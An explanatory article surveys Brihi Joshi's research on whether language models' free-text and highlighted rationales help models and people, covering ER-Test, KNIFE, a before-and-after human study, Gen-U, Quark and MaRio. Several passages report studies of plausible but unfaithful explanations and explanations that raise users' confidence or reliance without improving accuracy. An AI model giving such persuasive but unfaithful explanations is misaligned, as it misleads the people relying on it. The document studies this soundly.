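# Brihi Joshi's research on whether language models' explanations help people

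## Background and first work: using explanations to train models (to 2022)

Brihi Joshi is a computer scientist who studies the explanations that language models give for their answers. A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it, and it can produce explanations as readily as answers. These explanations may help train other models or help a person who is stuck on a question, or they may just sound right. Since 2022, Joshi and her coauthors have run experiments to test these possibilities.

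Joshi comes from New Delhi. She studied computer science at IIIT Delhi and then worked as an analyst in regulatory engineering at Goldman Sachs. She told Hsu (2024, *Ph.D. Student Named Apple Scholar for Human-Centered LLM Research*) that software work left her feeling constrained, and she moved to the University of Southern California (USC) for a doctorate with Xiang Ren and Swabha Swayamdipta. She held an Amazon fellowship in 2023–24 and called her subject "human-grounded explainability" in USC's *2023-2024 Amazon ML Fellows*. Apple (2024) then chose her as one of its Scholars in AI and machine learning. Joshi still described herself on her personal page as a fifth-year doctoral candidate in May 2026, and the USC INK Lab, where she works, did not list her among its alumni that November.

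### Rationales and what makes one good

Researchers also call an explanation of this kind a rationale, and there are two main forms. An extractive rationale picks out the words of the input that mattered most to the answer. For the film review "a thin plot, but a superb cast" and the verdict "positive", it might be just the word "superb". A person can mark these words by hand, or a program can compute them by inspecting the model. A free-text rationale explains the answer in ordinary sentences, such as "The reviewer admires the cast more than he minds the plot." Free text can include facts that aren't in the input, which makes it suitable for questions about the world. It is less closely tied to the model's computation, because the model generates it like any other text.

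An example that Joshi gave Hsu, the question of whether Australia is bigger than the United States, helps to separate four properties of such a text. Suppose a model answers "no" and adds that Australia covers 7.7 million square kilometres and the United States 9.8 million. This rationale is *plausible* if readers find it convincing, and most would because it gives two precise figures. It is *faithful* if it reflects how the model arrived at "no". The model may have compared the two areas. But it may instead answer "no" to nearly any question about whether some country is bigger than the United States, and have added the figures afterwards. The rationale would then be true and plausible but unfaithful.

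*Simulatability* is how well a person can predict the model's own answer from the rationale. If the model had swapped the two figures and answered "yes", a reader of the swapped figures would correctly predict "yes", so simulatability would be high even though the answer is wrong. *Human utility* requires that a person who got the question wrong before reading the rationale gets it right afterward. The original figures have utility for someone who had guessed "yes", but the swapped figures would not. Even the correct figures have no utility in this sense for a geographer who already knew the answer.

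Plausibility and faithfulness are the two terms people most often confuse. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) described a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations. It learns to sound like people, but nothing in its training ties it to the model whose decisions it explains. They warned that when the stakes are high, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. Their *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treated the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, since an explanation can persuade people whether or not the model was right. Faithfulness is still hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. Researchers rely on proxies with differing assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a November 2026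 thesis, describes validating those proxies as an open problem.

Two sets of test questions recur in this work. StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that require combining several facts. A question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" requires knowing when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared. Guessing scores about 50%. OpenBookQA imitates science exams and offers four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. Both sets supply a correct answer to each question (the gold label) and a human-written explanation of that answer (the gold rationale).

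### ER-Test: penalising a model for looking at the wrong words

A model can score well by relying on misleading patterns in its training data. In *XMD*, Lee, Kadakia and colleagues (2022) show a hate-speech classifier that associated the word "muslims" with the label "hate" regardless of context. Such a shortcut can go unnoticed when the test data resemble the training data, then fail on data that differ.

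Explanation regularisation is one remedy. Its users add a penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training drives down, whenever the words a model relies on differ from those that people marked. Earlier studies had found mixed results, mostly on test data much like the training data. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, a paper in the Findings of the EMNLP conference, asked what happens on data that differ. The loss is

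L = L_task + λ · Φ(m, h)

Here L_task is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers. The vector m scores each input word from 0 to 1 by how strongly it pushes the model towards the correct label. The vector h holds the human marks, 1 for important and 0 for unimportant. Φ measures the gap between m and h, and λ sets how heavily that gap counts.

Joshi and colleagues computed m in three ways. The first used gradients, which show how much the output would shift if a word's representation changed slightly. The second used the attention weights in the model's last layer, and the third used UNIREX, a method that trains a model to produce the scores. For Φ they compared six criteria. Mean squared error averages (m − h)² over the words, mean absolute error averages |m − h|, and Huber loss combines the two. Binary cross-entropy and Kullback–Leibler divergence come from information theory and penalise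 low scores on words that people marked. Order loss is the most lenient, since it falls to zero once every important word outscores every unimportant one.

Some of these losses are similar despite their different names. The Huber loss switches to its absolute form only when the average gap reaches 1, which almost never happens with scores between 0 and 1, so it is effectively half the squared error. When the human marks are 0 and 1, the printed formulas for cross-entropy and Kullback–Leibler divergence are the same.

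The framework has three kinds of out-of-distribution test:

- **Unseen datasets** pose the same task on other material. A model that learned from short film reviews has to judge restaurant reviews, for instance.
- **Contrast sets** contain real examples that people have edited slightly so that the meaning changes, as when "big dog" becomes "small dog". A model gets credit for consistency only if it answers the original and all its edited versions correctly.
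- **Functional tests** use artificial sentences, built from templates, to probe one ability at a time, such as handling negation or tolerating typos.

The main experiments covered two tasks and six datasets. For sentiment analysis, the model, BigBird-Base, was trained on short film reviews (SST) and tested on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and long film reviews (Movies). For natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, it was trained on e-SNLI and tested on MNLI. The contrast sets and functional tests came from other collections, including IMDb film reviews. The table gives the results for mean absolute error, the criterion that did best on sentiment. Figures are percentages of correct answers, except for MNLI, which uses macro F1, a score that weights all answer classes equally.

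| Source of word scores | SST (seen) | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | MNLI | IMDb consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.22 | 90.72 | 92.07 | 89.83 | 46.15 | 73.90 |
| Gradients | 94.11 | 92.02 | 94.55 | 95.50 | 52.41 | 81.48 |
| Attention | 93.89 | 92.18 | 94.75 | 96.17 | 50.26 | 81.28 |
| UNIREX | 94.65 | 90.15 | 92.07 | 94.50 | 44.23 | 76.30 |

The penalty changes almost nothing on familiar data but can add several points on unfamiliar data. That would explain why earlier studies, which mostly looked at familiar data, disagreed about its value. The gains are uneven, though, and consistency on the contrast set for language inference started at 16.84% and never rose above 19.29%. UNIREX often did worse than no penalty, and with cross-entropy it lowered accuracy on Movies to 74.67%. Joshi and colleagues suspect this happened because they had switched off the part of UNIREX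 that optimises for faithfulness. If so, faithfulness matters in practice, because correcting scores that do not reflect what the model uses may not correct the model.

The evidence for how the six criteria rank is weaker than the evidence for using a penalty at all. Joshi and colleagues suggest that absolute error did best on sentiment because it is neither too strict nor too lax, but no criterion was consistently best on language inference. Cross-entropy and Kullback–Leibler divergence, which are identical in theory, reached 53.68 and 46.57 on MNLI with gradient scores. Either the code rescales the scores in a way the formulas omit, or three training runs per setting are too few to average out much of the noise.

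Marking individual reviews was partly unnecessary. When the researchers marked words automatically, using general lists of sentiment words, the gradient method reached 95.83% accuracy on Movies, against 95.50% with marks made review by review, and consistency on the IMDb contrast set rose to 83.47%. The word lists did worse on the functional tests, where only one of the models that used them beat the baseline. Still, if word lists do nearly as well as marks on individual reviews, much of the benefit on sentiment probably comes from steering the model towards emotive words, and less from teaching it how people reason. The researchers also tried marking only some of the training reviews, choosing those where the model's top word scores were lowest. Accuracy on Movies was 96.50% with 5% of reviews marked, but 93.50% with 50% marked. The researchers give no good explanation for why accuracy fell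 with more annotation.

Highlighting words takes time that could go into labelling more reviews. To compare the two, Joshi and colleagues had 178 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, annotate 200 film reviews. On average, choosing a label took 141 seconds per review, highlighting the words that support a known label took 110 seconds, and doing both took 263 seconds. They then started with 1,000 labelled reviews and built training sets of the size each kind of work would yield in a given time. Half an hour of highlighting, enough for 16 reviews, gave on average about the same accuracy as 24 hours of labelling, enough for 615.

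That ratio somewhat overstates the advantage of highlighting. Small batches of new labels tended to lower accuracy at first, which Joshi and colleagues attribute to new annotators judging differently from the original ones, so labelling started at a disadvantage. The highlighters were also given the correct label instead of having to choose it. After 48 hours, highlighting alone no longer had an advantage, with consistency on the IMDb contrast set at 77.12% for labels, 78.74% for labels with highlights and 73.39% for highlights alone. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend highlighting for small budgets and labelling for large ones.

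Lee and colleagues, including Joshi, built the same penalty into a debugging tool called XMD. It shows which words influenced a model's answers, lets a user click on those that should count for more or less, and retrains the model. They report gains of up to 18% on unfamiliar data, though those tests used existing annotations and word lists instead of feedback from live users.

### KNIFE: passing on what a rationale contains

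Free-text explanations, unlike highlighting, can supply facts that a question leaves out. *KNIFE* (Chan, Zeng and colleagues, 2022), a project led by Aaron Chan and Zhiyuan Zeng with Joshi as a coauthor, tried to use them to train small models, those with under a billion parameters. Because a correct rationale more or less gives away the answer, a model can be given one during training but not during testing. The obvious methods work poorly under this restriction. A model trained with rationales appended to its questions performs badly when they are missing. A self-rationalising model, which learns to write the rationale along with its answer, has to learn two tasks at once, and errors in its rationales can lead to wrong answers.

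KNIFE uses two T5 models, a teacher and a student. T5 has an encoder, which turns each word of the input into a list of numbers called a hidden state, and a decoder, which uses those states to score the possible answers. Within the encoder, each state can include information from the others.

The teacher is trained first. Its input is the question followed by the gold rationale, and it learns in the usual way to give the correct answer. However, a mask hides the rationale's encoder states from the decoder, which can use only the states of the question's words. Because of this bottleneck, the rationale can affect the answer only by changing the question's states in the encoder, so training pushes the rationale's content into those states.

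The student then receives the question alone, and learns to reproduce the states that the teacher computed with the rationale's help. Its loss is

L = λ_in · L_in + λ_out · L_out

L_in is the mean squared distance between the student's and the teacher's encoder states, averaged over the words of the question. L_out is the same quantity for the decoder states, averaged over the words of all the answer options. Each λ is 0 or 1, and both are 1 by default. The loss contains no term for answering correctly, and adding one lowered accuracy. The researchers included the bottleneck because the student has no rationale states of its own to match against the teacher's. Removing it lowered accuracy on OpenBookQA from 61.53% to 58.47%.

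The main comparison used T5-Base (220 million parameters) and T5-Large (770 million), with teacher and student of the same size. Figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training method | OpenBookQA, Base | StrategyQA, Base | OpenBookQA, Large | StrategyQA, Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question to answer, no rationales | 57.93 | 59.05 | 65.60 | 57.58 |
| Model writes answer, then rationale | 53.93 | 51.84 | 61.93 | 57.58 |
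| Model writes rationale, then answer | 55.53 | 58.65 | 61.87 | 63.66 |
| Rationale appended during training | 53.73 | 49.97 | 61.27 | 53.24 |
| KNIFE | 61.53 | 60.45 | 68.73 | 63.79 |

KNIFE scores highest in every column, though its lead over the self-rationalising model in the last column is negligible. It is also the only method using rationales that beats plain fine-tuning in every column. GPT-3, a far larger model with 175 billion parameters, scored 86.40% on OpenBookQA when prompted to reason before answering, so KNIFE improved small models but did not bring them level with much larger ones.

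The Base teacher, which was given the rationales, scored 73.80% on OpenBookQA and 66.20% on StrategyQA, so the student closed roughly a fifth of the gap between plain fine-tuning and its teacher. To test whether the content of the rationales mattered, Chan and colleagues shuffled them so that each question came with one written for another. Accuracy fell to 59.07% on OpenBookQA and 56.91% on StrategyQA. The OpenBookQA score was still slightly above plain fine-tuning, so part of the small gain there may come from the procedure itself. Rationales written by GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, worked as well as human ones.

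KNIFE did not improve on plain fine-tuning on two other datasets. On ECQA, which consists of commonsense questions with five options, plain fine-tuning scored 62.02% and KNIFE 56.12%. On QuaRTz, which asks how one quantity changes with another, the scores were 68.20% and 68.41%, a difference well within the noise. Chan and colleagues blame the gold rationales. A good one from OpenBookQA accompanies a question about where fog is likely, with a marsh among the options. It states that fog forms when water vapour condenses in the air, so the reader or model still has to infer the answer. One from ECQA accompanies a question about what a person might see at the scene of a brutal killing. It defines "bloody mess" as something covered in blood and then states the answer, that a person might see a bloody mess there.

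To check how often rationales restate the answer, Chan and colleagues trained a model to pick the answer from the rationale alone. It was right 97.69% of the time on ECQA and 58.53% on OpenBookQA. The ECQA result supports their diagnosis that a teacher given such a rationale can copy the answer, so its hidden states hold little that would help with a new question. The case is weaker for QuaRTz, which they left out of the check. The QuaRTz rationale they cite as a poor one explains that faster things have more kinetic energy, a general rule from which the answer follows in one step.

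Neither paper tests whether people answer questions better after reading an explanation. ER-Test measures a model's accuracy after it has trained on people's highlights, and KNIFE measures the accuracy of a student model that writes no explanation. The ECQA rationale about the bloody mess was of little use to the student, but it would immediately lead most uncertain readers to the right answer. Chan and colleagues note that people can often get the answer from such rationales without seeing the question. How much an explanation helps a model is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps a reader, which Joshi and her coauthors measured with human participants in 2023.

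## The 2023 experiment: do rationales help people answer questions?

Researchers had mostly judged free-text rationales by plausibility, by asking people whether a rationale seemed to support the model's label. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, considered this test too weak. A reader can agree that a text supports "yes" without knowing whether "yes" is correct. Joshi and colleagues proposed judging a rationale by its human utility, meaning what it enables a reader without specialist knowledge to do.

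Sun, Swayamdipta (Joshi's supervisor) and colleagues had partly addressed this question in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022). They showed raters 120 commonsense questions with the correct answers and asked which rationales supplied background knowledge that would help someone answer. Raters found such knowledge in 85.8% of the human-written rationales from ECQA, the dataset on which KNIFE had failed, and in 30.0% of those from an older collection, CoS-E. In a second comparison, they found it in about 63% of the ECQA rationales and about 42% of those generated by a T5 model. The ECQA rationales were the same in both comparisons, so the drop from 86% to 63% suggests that ratings depend partly on what a rationale is compared with. The raters also knew the correct answers, so their ratings could not show whether a rationale would have helped them find those answers.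 Kunz, Jirenius and colleagues similarly questioned how well such ratings predict an explanation's usefulness to a model in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*.

### The before-and-after test

In the new test, people answer a question, read a model's rationale and answer again. For the question about Australia and the United States that Joshi gave Hsu, where the correct answer is "no", there are four possible outcomes:

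| First answer | Second answer | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (wrong) | No (right) | Useful |
| Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | Not useful |
| No (right) | Yes (wrong) | Not useful |
| No (right) | No (right) | Unsure |

The third outcome could happen to someone who guessed correctly and then read a rationale with the two countries' areas swapped. The fourth is "unsure" because the reader may have known the answer before seeing the rationale. Joshi and colleagues accept that the rationale may still have helped, but they wanted to count only cases where it was solely responsible for the right answer.

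They used StrategyQA and OpenBookQA because people don't already outperform models on these questions, as they do on simpler commonsense ones, which leaves room for a rationale to help. Five Mechanical Turk workers answered each question before and after reading a rationale, without seeing the model's answer. The majority answers before and after determined the category. Three models wrote the rationales: GPT-3, prompted with six worked examples; T5-3B, the 3-billion-parameter T5, fine-tuned on 128 examples; and the smaller T5-Large, fine-tuned on the whole training set. All figures are percentages.

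| | GPT-3 | T5-3B | T5-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| **StrategyQA:** model's own accuracy | 60.04 | 56.70 | 67.03 |
| Useful | 20.30 | 18.12 | 15.06 |
| Not useful | 25.76 | 35.15 | 44.10 |
| Unsure | 53.93 | 46.72 | 40.82 |
| **OpenBookQA:** useful | 16.06 | 14.85 | 14.85 |
| Not useful | 54.21 | 50.60 | 59.83 |
| Unsure | 29.71 | 34.53 | 25.30 |

T5-Large was the most accurate model on StrategyQA, but its rationales helped readers least. Of GPT-3's 458 rationales, 93 were useful, compared with 69 of T5-Large's, a difference only a little larger than chance might produce. The difference in rationales that were not useful, 118 for GPT-3 and 202 for T5-Large, is much too large to be due to chance.

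Adding the useful and unsure rows gives the share of questions that readers eventually got right. Readers got 74% right with GPT-3's rationales, well above GPT-3's own accuracy of 60%. Those given T5-Large's rationales got 56% right, fewer than if they had just copied the model's answers.

### Can anything predict which rationales help?

Testing rationales on people is slow and expensive, so Joshi and colleagues looked for a cheaper indicator of utility. An obvious candidate was whether the model had answered the question correctly. They measured how strongly this was associated with utility using Theil's U, which is 0 when knowing one variable gives no information about another and 1 when it determines the other completely. For the three models together, U was 0.035 on StrategyQA and 0.022 on OpenBookQA.

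Joshi and colleagues describe this association as close to none, which fits T5-Large (Theil's U of 0.005 on StrategyQA) better than GPT-3 (0.111). U can be low even when two things are clearly related. If GPT-3's rationales had failed readers on 9% of the questions it answered correctly and 51% of those it got wrong, U would still be only about 0.11. So GPT-3's correct answers may have come with much better rationales than its wrong ones.

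Resemblance to the gold rationale was no better a guide to utility. Joshi and colleagues measured it with BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by meaning, and found an association with utility of 0.041 on another scale from 0 to 1. One rationale that did help readers was about whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. Its dates for the start of that movement (the late 1600s) and Capone's birth (1888) were both wrong, but they led readers to the right answer.

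*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found a similar mismatch between what helps models and what suits people. The step-by-step reasoning of the model R1 was the best training material for other models, but people rated it the hardest to interpret. These ratings don't directly measure whether the reasoning helped anyone answer a question.

Joshi and colleagues also had workers mark the StrategyQA rationales for eight properties:

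- **Grammaticality** and **validity**: the text is grammatical and factually correct.
- **Coherence** and **conciseness**: it contains no irrelevant inventions and no redundant statements.
- **Leakage** and **novelty**: it gives the answer away, and it adds information to the question.
- **Association** and **contrast**: it supports the model's label, and it separates that label from the alternative.

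They then used a regression to estimate how likely a reader was to answer correctly after reading a rationale, controlling for the question, the model and whether the reader had been right beforehand. The estimate works out at about 33% for rationales with none of the properties and about 53% for those with all but coherence and association. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the other six properties correlate with utility. They add that readers can ignore irrelevant made-up details, and that support for the model's label matters little because the label may be wrong.

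The evidence for this is thin. Workers agreed only weakly about which properties a rationale had, with average agreement between 0.17 and 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For each of the ten pairs of properties with the largest positive effects, the standard deviation was larger than the effect. Joshi and colleagues highlight novelty in their abstract as a property associated with utility, but novelty by itself was associated with slightly lower odds of a right answer.

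### Using a rationale on a new question

A reader may switch from "yes" to "no" without understanding why. To check for this, Joshi and colleagues asked people to answer new questions, first unaided and then with the rationale from the original StrategyQA question. GPT-3 wrote the new questions, and workers checked them. They were of three kinds:

- **Rephrased questions** keep the meaning. "Was Iggy Pop named after his father?" becomes a question about whether his name derives from his father's.
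- **Counterfactual questions** use the same facts but have the opposite answer. One rationale gives the area of the Moscow Kremlin as 68 acres and that of Disneyland as 85. The original question is whether the Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland, and the new one is whether it is bigger.
- **Similar-reasoning questions** reuse a step of the argument. A rationale about whether fruits rich in vitamin C can be unhealthy goes with a question about oranges.

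The table shows the percentage of new questions that people answered correctly after reading a rationale, with the three models combined. The columns group the rationales by how well they had worked on their original questions.

| New question | Useful | Not useful | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | 72.31 | 24.31 | 90.52 |
| Counterfactual | 68.20 | 39.26 | 55.03 |
| Similar reasoning | 45.69 | 38.54 | 71.77 |

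Joshi and colleagues report that useful rationales raised accuracy on new questions, while "not useful" ones often lowered it. For rephrased questions this is almost true by definition, because a rationale is labelled "not useful" when readers get nearly the same question wrong. The result for counterfactual questions is more convincing. A reader who had learned only the original answer from the rationale would get these wrong, yet people given useful rationales were right 68% of the time.

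The similar-reasoning result is weak because, even with useful rationales, people did slightly worse than a coin toss, though human-written rationales in the same category brought them to 74%. The high figure in the "unsure" column may also mislead, since it is a final score and not a gain. Joshi and colleagues say "unsure" rationales helped people less on these questions than useful ones did, which is possible if people already knew many of the answers.

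Even so, they considered success on new questions the best available sign of utility. In the same paper, they replaced the reader in this test with a language model, which gave them an automatic score, Gen-U, to use in training.

### Problems with the measure

The "not useful" category includes both rationales that point to the wrong answer and rationales that give relevant information but don't lead readers to the right one. One rationale was for the question of whether the rapper 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins. The correct answer is "no", but the rationale says that the two have recorded together and that Atkins has a reputation as a good friend, which could easily turn a right answer into a wrong one. Another was for the question of whether the gods Apollo and Baldur share similar interests, where the correct answer is "yes". It says that Apollo is the god of the sun and the arts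 and Baldur the god of light and peace. This information is relevant, but readers failed to draw the conclusion. Joshi and colleagues sometimes call the whole category misleading, which is fair only to the first rationale.

The published percentages give a minimum for how often T5-Large's rationales misled people. Readers of GPT-3's rationales had 54% of the StrategyQA questions right both before and after reading them, so they must have had at least 54% right at the start. Readers of T5-Large's rationales had only 41% right both times. If the two groups began about equally well on the same questions, T5-Large's rationales turned a right majority answer into a wrong one on at least 13% of them. The data that Joshi and colleagues released include the answers from before and after each rationale, so an exact count is possible.

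Counting the "unsure" cases makes the rationales look worse than they were. A rationale can only be useful where readers start out wrong, so at most 46% of GPT-3's rationales on StrategyQA could have qualified. Without the unsure cases, the useful share for GPT-3 rises from 20% to 44%. The share is 34% for T5-3B and 25% for T5-Large, and the order of the models stays the same.

Guessing is harder to deal with. StrategyQA questions have two possible answers, and people asked twice may change theirs for reasons unrelated to the rationale. If all five workers guessed at random both times, a quarter of the rationales would count as useful, more than any model achieved. A group that answered twice without a rationale would have shown how often answers change anyway, but the appendix reports no such group. The researchers did require workers to pass a qualification test, and they excluded those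 who finished in under five seconds.

Pure guessing can't explain all the results, because it would have affected the three models equally and would not have made workers agree more after reading the rationales. Agreement rose from 0.18 before the rationales to 0.47 with GPT-3's, but only to 0.24 with T5-Large's. It may have risen partly because workers were following the instructions, which urged them to use the explanations. In one worked example, a person switches to "yes" on whether surgery can prevent an existential crisis because the explanation says that surgery can help people find meaning. Joshi and colleagues recognise that people can guess on these tasks and suggest testing rationales on questions without answer options.

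Utility is also distinct from simulatability and faithfulness, so a useful rationale reveals little about the model that wrote it. Joshi and colleagues asked readers to find the correct answer because they wanted to study how rationales pass on knowledge.

Testing simulatability requires a different experiment, such as the one in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). Its 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

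### Experiments with newer models

GPT-3 and the T5 models are now of historical interest, and the 2023 percentages don't apply to their successors. Newer experiments tend to show people the model's answer so that researchers can measure what an explanation adds to it. The 2023 experiment had no group that saw only the answer, so it couldn't measure this. GPT-3's rationales may have been useful partly because they revealed its answer more often than the T5 models' rationales did.

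Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI system's answer from the effect of an explanation by showing them one after the other. The 27 participants first solved visual pattern puzzles alone, then saw the answer, then saw an explanation, which was either text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap from another model. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation, while their confidence rose only after the explanation.

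The result was very different when Cohen and colleagues gave people verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with answers from ChatGPT-5. People who saw only the answer got 48.5% right, and those who also saw the model's explanation got 72.5%. The group with explanations accepted more of the model's correct answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and found the right answer more often when the model was wrong (47.5% against 27.5%). There were only 20 people in each group, but the effect is large. This is probably because readers can check a verbal argument against the text of the question, which is much harder with a description of a visual pattern.

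People had even less to check in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). Its 320 participants looked at a short table of facts about a person and predicted whether that person earned above a threshold or passed a course. Seeing GPT-4o's explanations did not make them more accurate than seeing only its prediction. With explanations, they followed the model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) found that explanations also made people more likely to judge a model's exam answers correct, whether or not they were.

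Explanations can improve people's overall accuracy without making them more discerning, simply by leading them to follow a mostly correct model more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, with a 95% confidence interval from no increase to a 33% increase. They did not measurably help participants tell good advice from bad.

Expert readers may get more out of an explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw step-by-step explanations from GPT-4 were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its standard output, a diagnosis with little or no explanation. However, GPT-4 itself was right more often when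 it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases rather than 75%. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but it was no longer significant when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. That restriction also removed cases where its help could have made the most difference.

When people can consult the underlying evidence, they seem to prefer it to an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a fact-checking experiment in which 208 crowdworkers could open the documents that the AI system had used. They overwhelmingly named these documents as their most useful source, whether or not they had also seen an explanation and whether or not the system was right. Those who said they relied heavily on the system used its explanations more, while those who relied on it less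 tended to go to the documents.

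## Training models to write better rationales (2023–2025)

In the 2023 experiment, T5-Large answered more StrategyQA questions correctly than GPT-3 did, but its rationales helped readers less. Joshi and colleagues therefore tried to train T5-Large to write more useful rationales. The training required scoring each of the thousands of rationales the model tried out, so they used their automatic metric, Gen-U, instead of human readers.

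### Gen-U: a model in place of the reader

Gen-U relies on the related questions from the same paper, which rephrase the original question, reverse its answer or reuse part of its reasoning. Two T5-Base models, both fine-tuned on StrategyQA, answer each related question. One sees only the question, while the other also sees the rationale that T5-Large wrote for the original question. Each related question then gets a score:

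- 1 if the answer is wrong without the rationale and right with it
- 0 if the answer is right both times
- −1 if the answer is wrong with the rationale

These values correspond to the "useful", "unsure" and "not useful" categories. A rationale's Gen-U score is the most common value across its related questions (about six on average).

One example is the rationale about the areas of the Moscow Kremlin (68 acres) and Disneyland (85 acres). The first question comes from the experiment, but the other questions and all the models' answers are illustrative.

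| Related question | Correct | Without rationale | With rationale | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Kremlin bigger than Disneyland? | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| Does Disneyland have room for the Kremlin? | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| Does Disneyland cover over 80 acres? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Does the Kremlin cover over 70 acres? | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| Could two Kremlins fit inside Disneyland? | No | No | Yes | −1 |

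The most frequent value is 1, so the rationale scores 1 despite the mistake on the last question.

On StrategyQA, Gen-U's association with human utility, measured by Theil's U, was 0.227 out of a possible 1. That is well above the 0.035 for the correctness of the model's answers, but Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that it is still low. One likely reason is that T5-Base is a poor stand-in for a person. The answers with and without the rationale also come from two separately trained models, so some of the differences between them may not be due to the rationale. The score is also not fully automatic, because it depends on about 13,400 related questions that GPT-3 wrote and workers checked.

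### Quark: learning from sorted examples

Gen-U gives one number for a whole rationale and doesn't indicate which words to change. To train on such a number, Joshi and colleagues used a method that Lu, Welleck and colleagues introduced in *Quark* (2022). It works in a loop:

1. **Sample.** The model writes new rationales for the training questions.
2. **Score.** A reward function, in this case Gen-U, scores each rationale.
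3. **Sort.** The program puts the rationales into bins by score. Joshi and colleagues used three bins, one for each possible Gen-U value.
4. **Label.** Each bin has its own control token, an artificial word that the program attaches to every example in the bin.
5. **Train.** The model learns to produce each rationale when given the question and the token for that rationale's bin.

The loop then repeats, with the model sampling rationales conditioned on the token for the best bin. After training, the researchers supply that same token to get good rationales. Bad rationales are also useful in training because they teach the model what the token for the worst bin means.

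In the training step, the model's parameters θ change so as to increase

log p_θ(y | x, r) − β · Σ KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ)

Here x is the question, y the rationale and r the control token. The first term increases with the probability the model gives the rationale under its control token. The second term measures, word by word, how far the model's predictions differ from those of the original model p₀, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Without the penalty, the model could score highly while its text became less readable.

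Lu and colleagues had designed Quark to remove unwanted behavior such as toxic language. They tested it by having GPT-2, an older language model, continue harmless prompts 25 times each. Quark cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation per prompt from 52.0% to 3.5%. The same software supplied the reward and judged toxicity, but human raters also found the text less toxic.

The effect on rationales was much smaller. The table gives percentages for StrategyQA, with counts in brackets calculated from those percentages and the 458 test questions listed in the paper's appendix.

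| | T5-Large before | T5-Large after | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 15.06 (69) | 17.01 (78) | 20.30 (93) |
| Not useful | 44.10 (202) | 40.20 (184) | 25.76 (118) |
| Unsure | 40.82 (187) | 42.79 (196) | 53.93 (247) |
| Model's own accuracy | 67.03 (307) | 65.06 (298) | 60.04 (275) |

Training led to nine more useful rationales but nine fewer correct answers. The number of rationales that were not useful fell by 18, which is more encouraging, but chance could easily produce either change in the rationales if the two rounds of human testing were independent. Joshi and colleagues conclude that small models can improve in this way, though they call the problem difficult.

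Gen-U's weak link to human utility is only part of the explanation. Training also barely raised Gen-U itself, from an average of −0.315 to −0.26 on a scale from −1 to 1. Even with a perfect measure of utility, so small an improvement might have achieved little.

### MaRio: several rewards at once

Sahana Ramnath, a coauthor of the earlier 2023 paper, led the next attempt. *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024, describes a method called MaRio. It rewards several qualities that the researchers considered necessary in any good rationale, rather than scoring usefulness directly.

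They first had GPT-3 write five rationales for each training question and kept those that led it to the correct answer. They then fine-tuned T5-Large on these rationales to write a rationale followed by an answer. This model was their baseline, and MaRio trained it further with four rewards. In the formulas, Q is the question, R the rationale and O the correct answer.

- **Plausibility = VERA(R).** VERA is an 11-billion-parameter model that rates from 0 to 1 how believable a statement is. Plausibility here means only that the rationale makes sense on its own, and VERA sees neither the question nor the answer.
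- **Consistency = P(O | Q, R) − P(O | Q).** This is how much more probable the correct answer becomes when a small model reads the rationale along with the question. It ranges from −1 to 1.
- **Diversity = u₂ · u₃ · u₄.** Each uₙ is the number of different n-word sequences in the rationale divided by the total number of such sequences, so repetition lowers the score.
- **Correctness** is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

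Consistency, like Gen-U, compares a model's answers with and without the rationale. But consistency uses the original question, so a rationale can score well just by stating the answer.

MaRio extends Quark by giving each rationale a separate control token for every reward. The classic version uses all four tokens from the start, while the additive version begins with one reward and adds the others in stages. Four rewards can be ordered in 24 ways, too many to test, so the researchers considered only two, starting with either the baseline's strongest qualities or its weakest. Neither order was best on every dataset.

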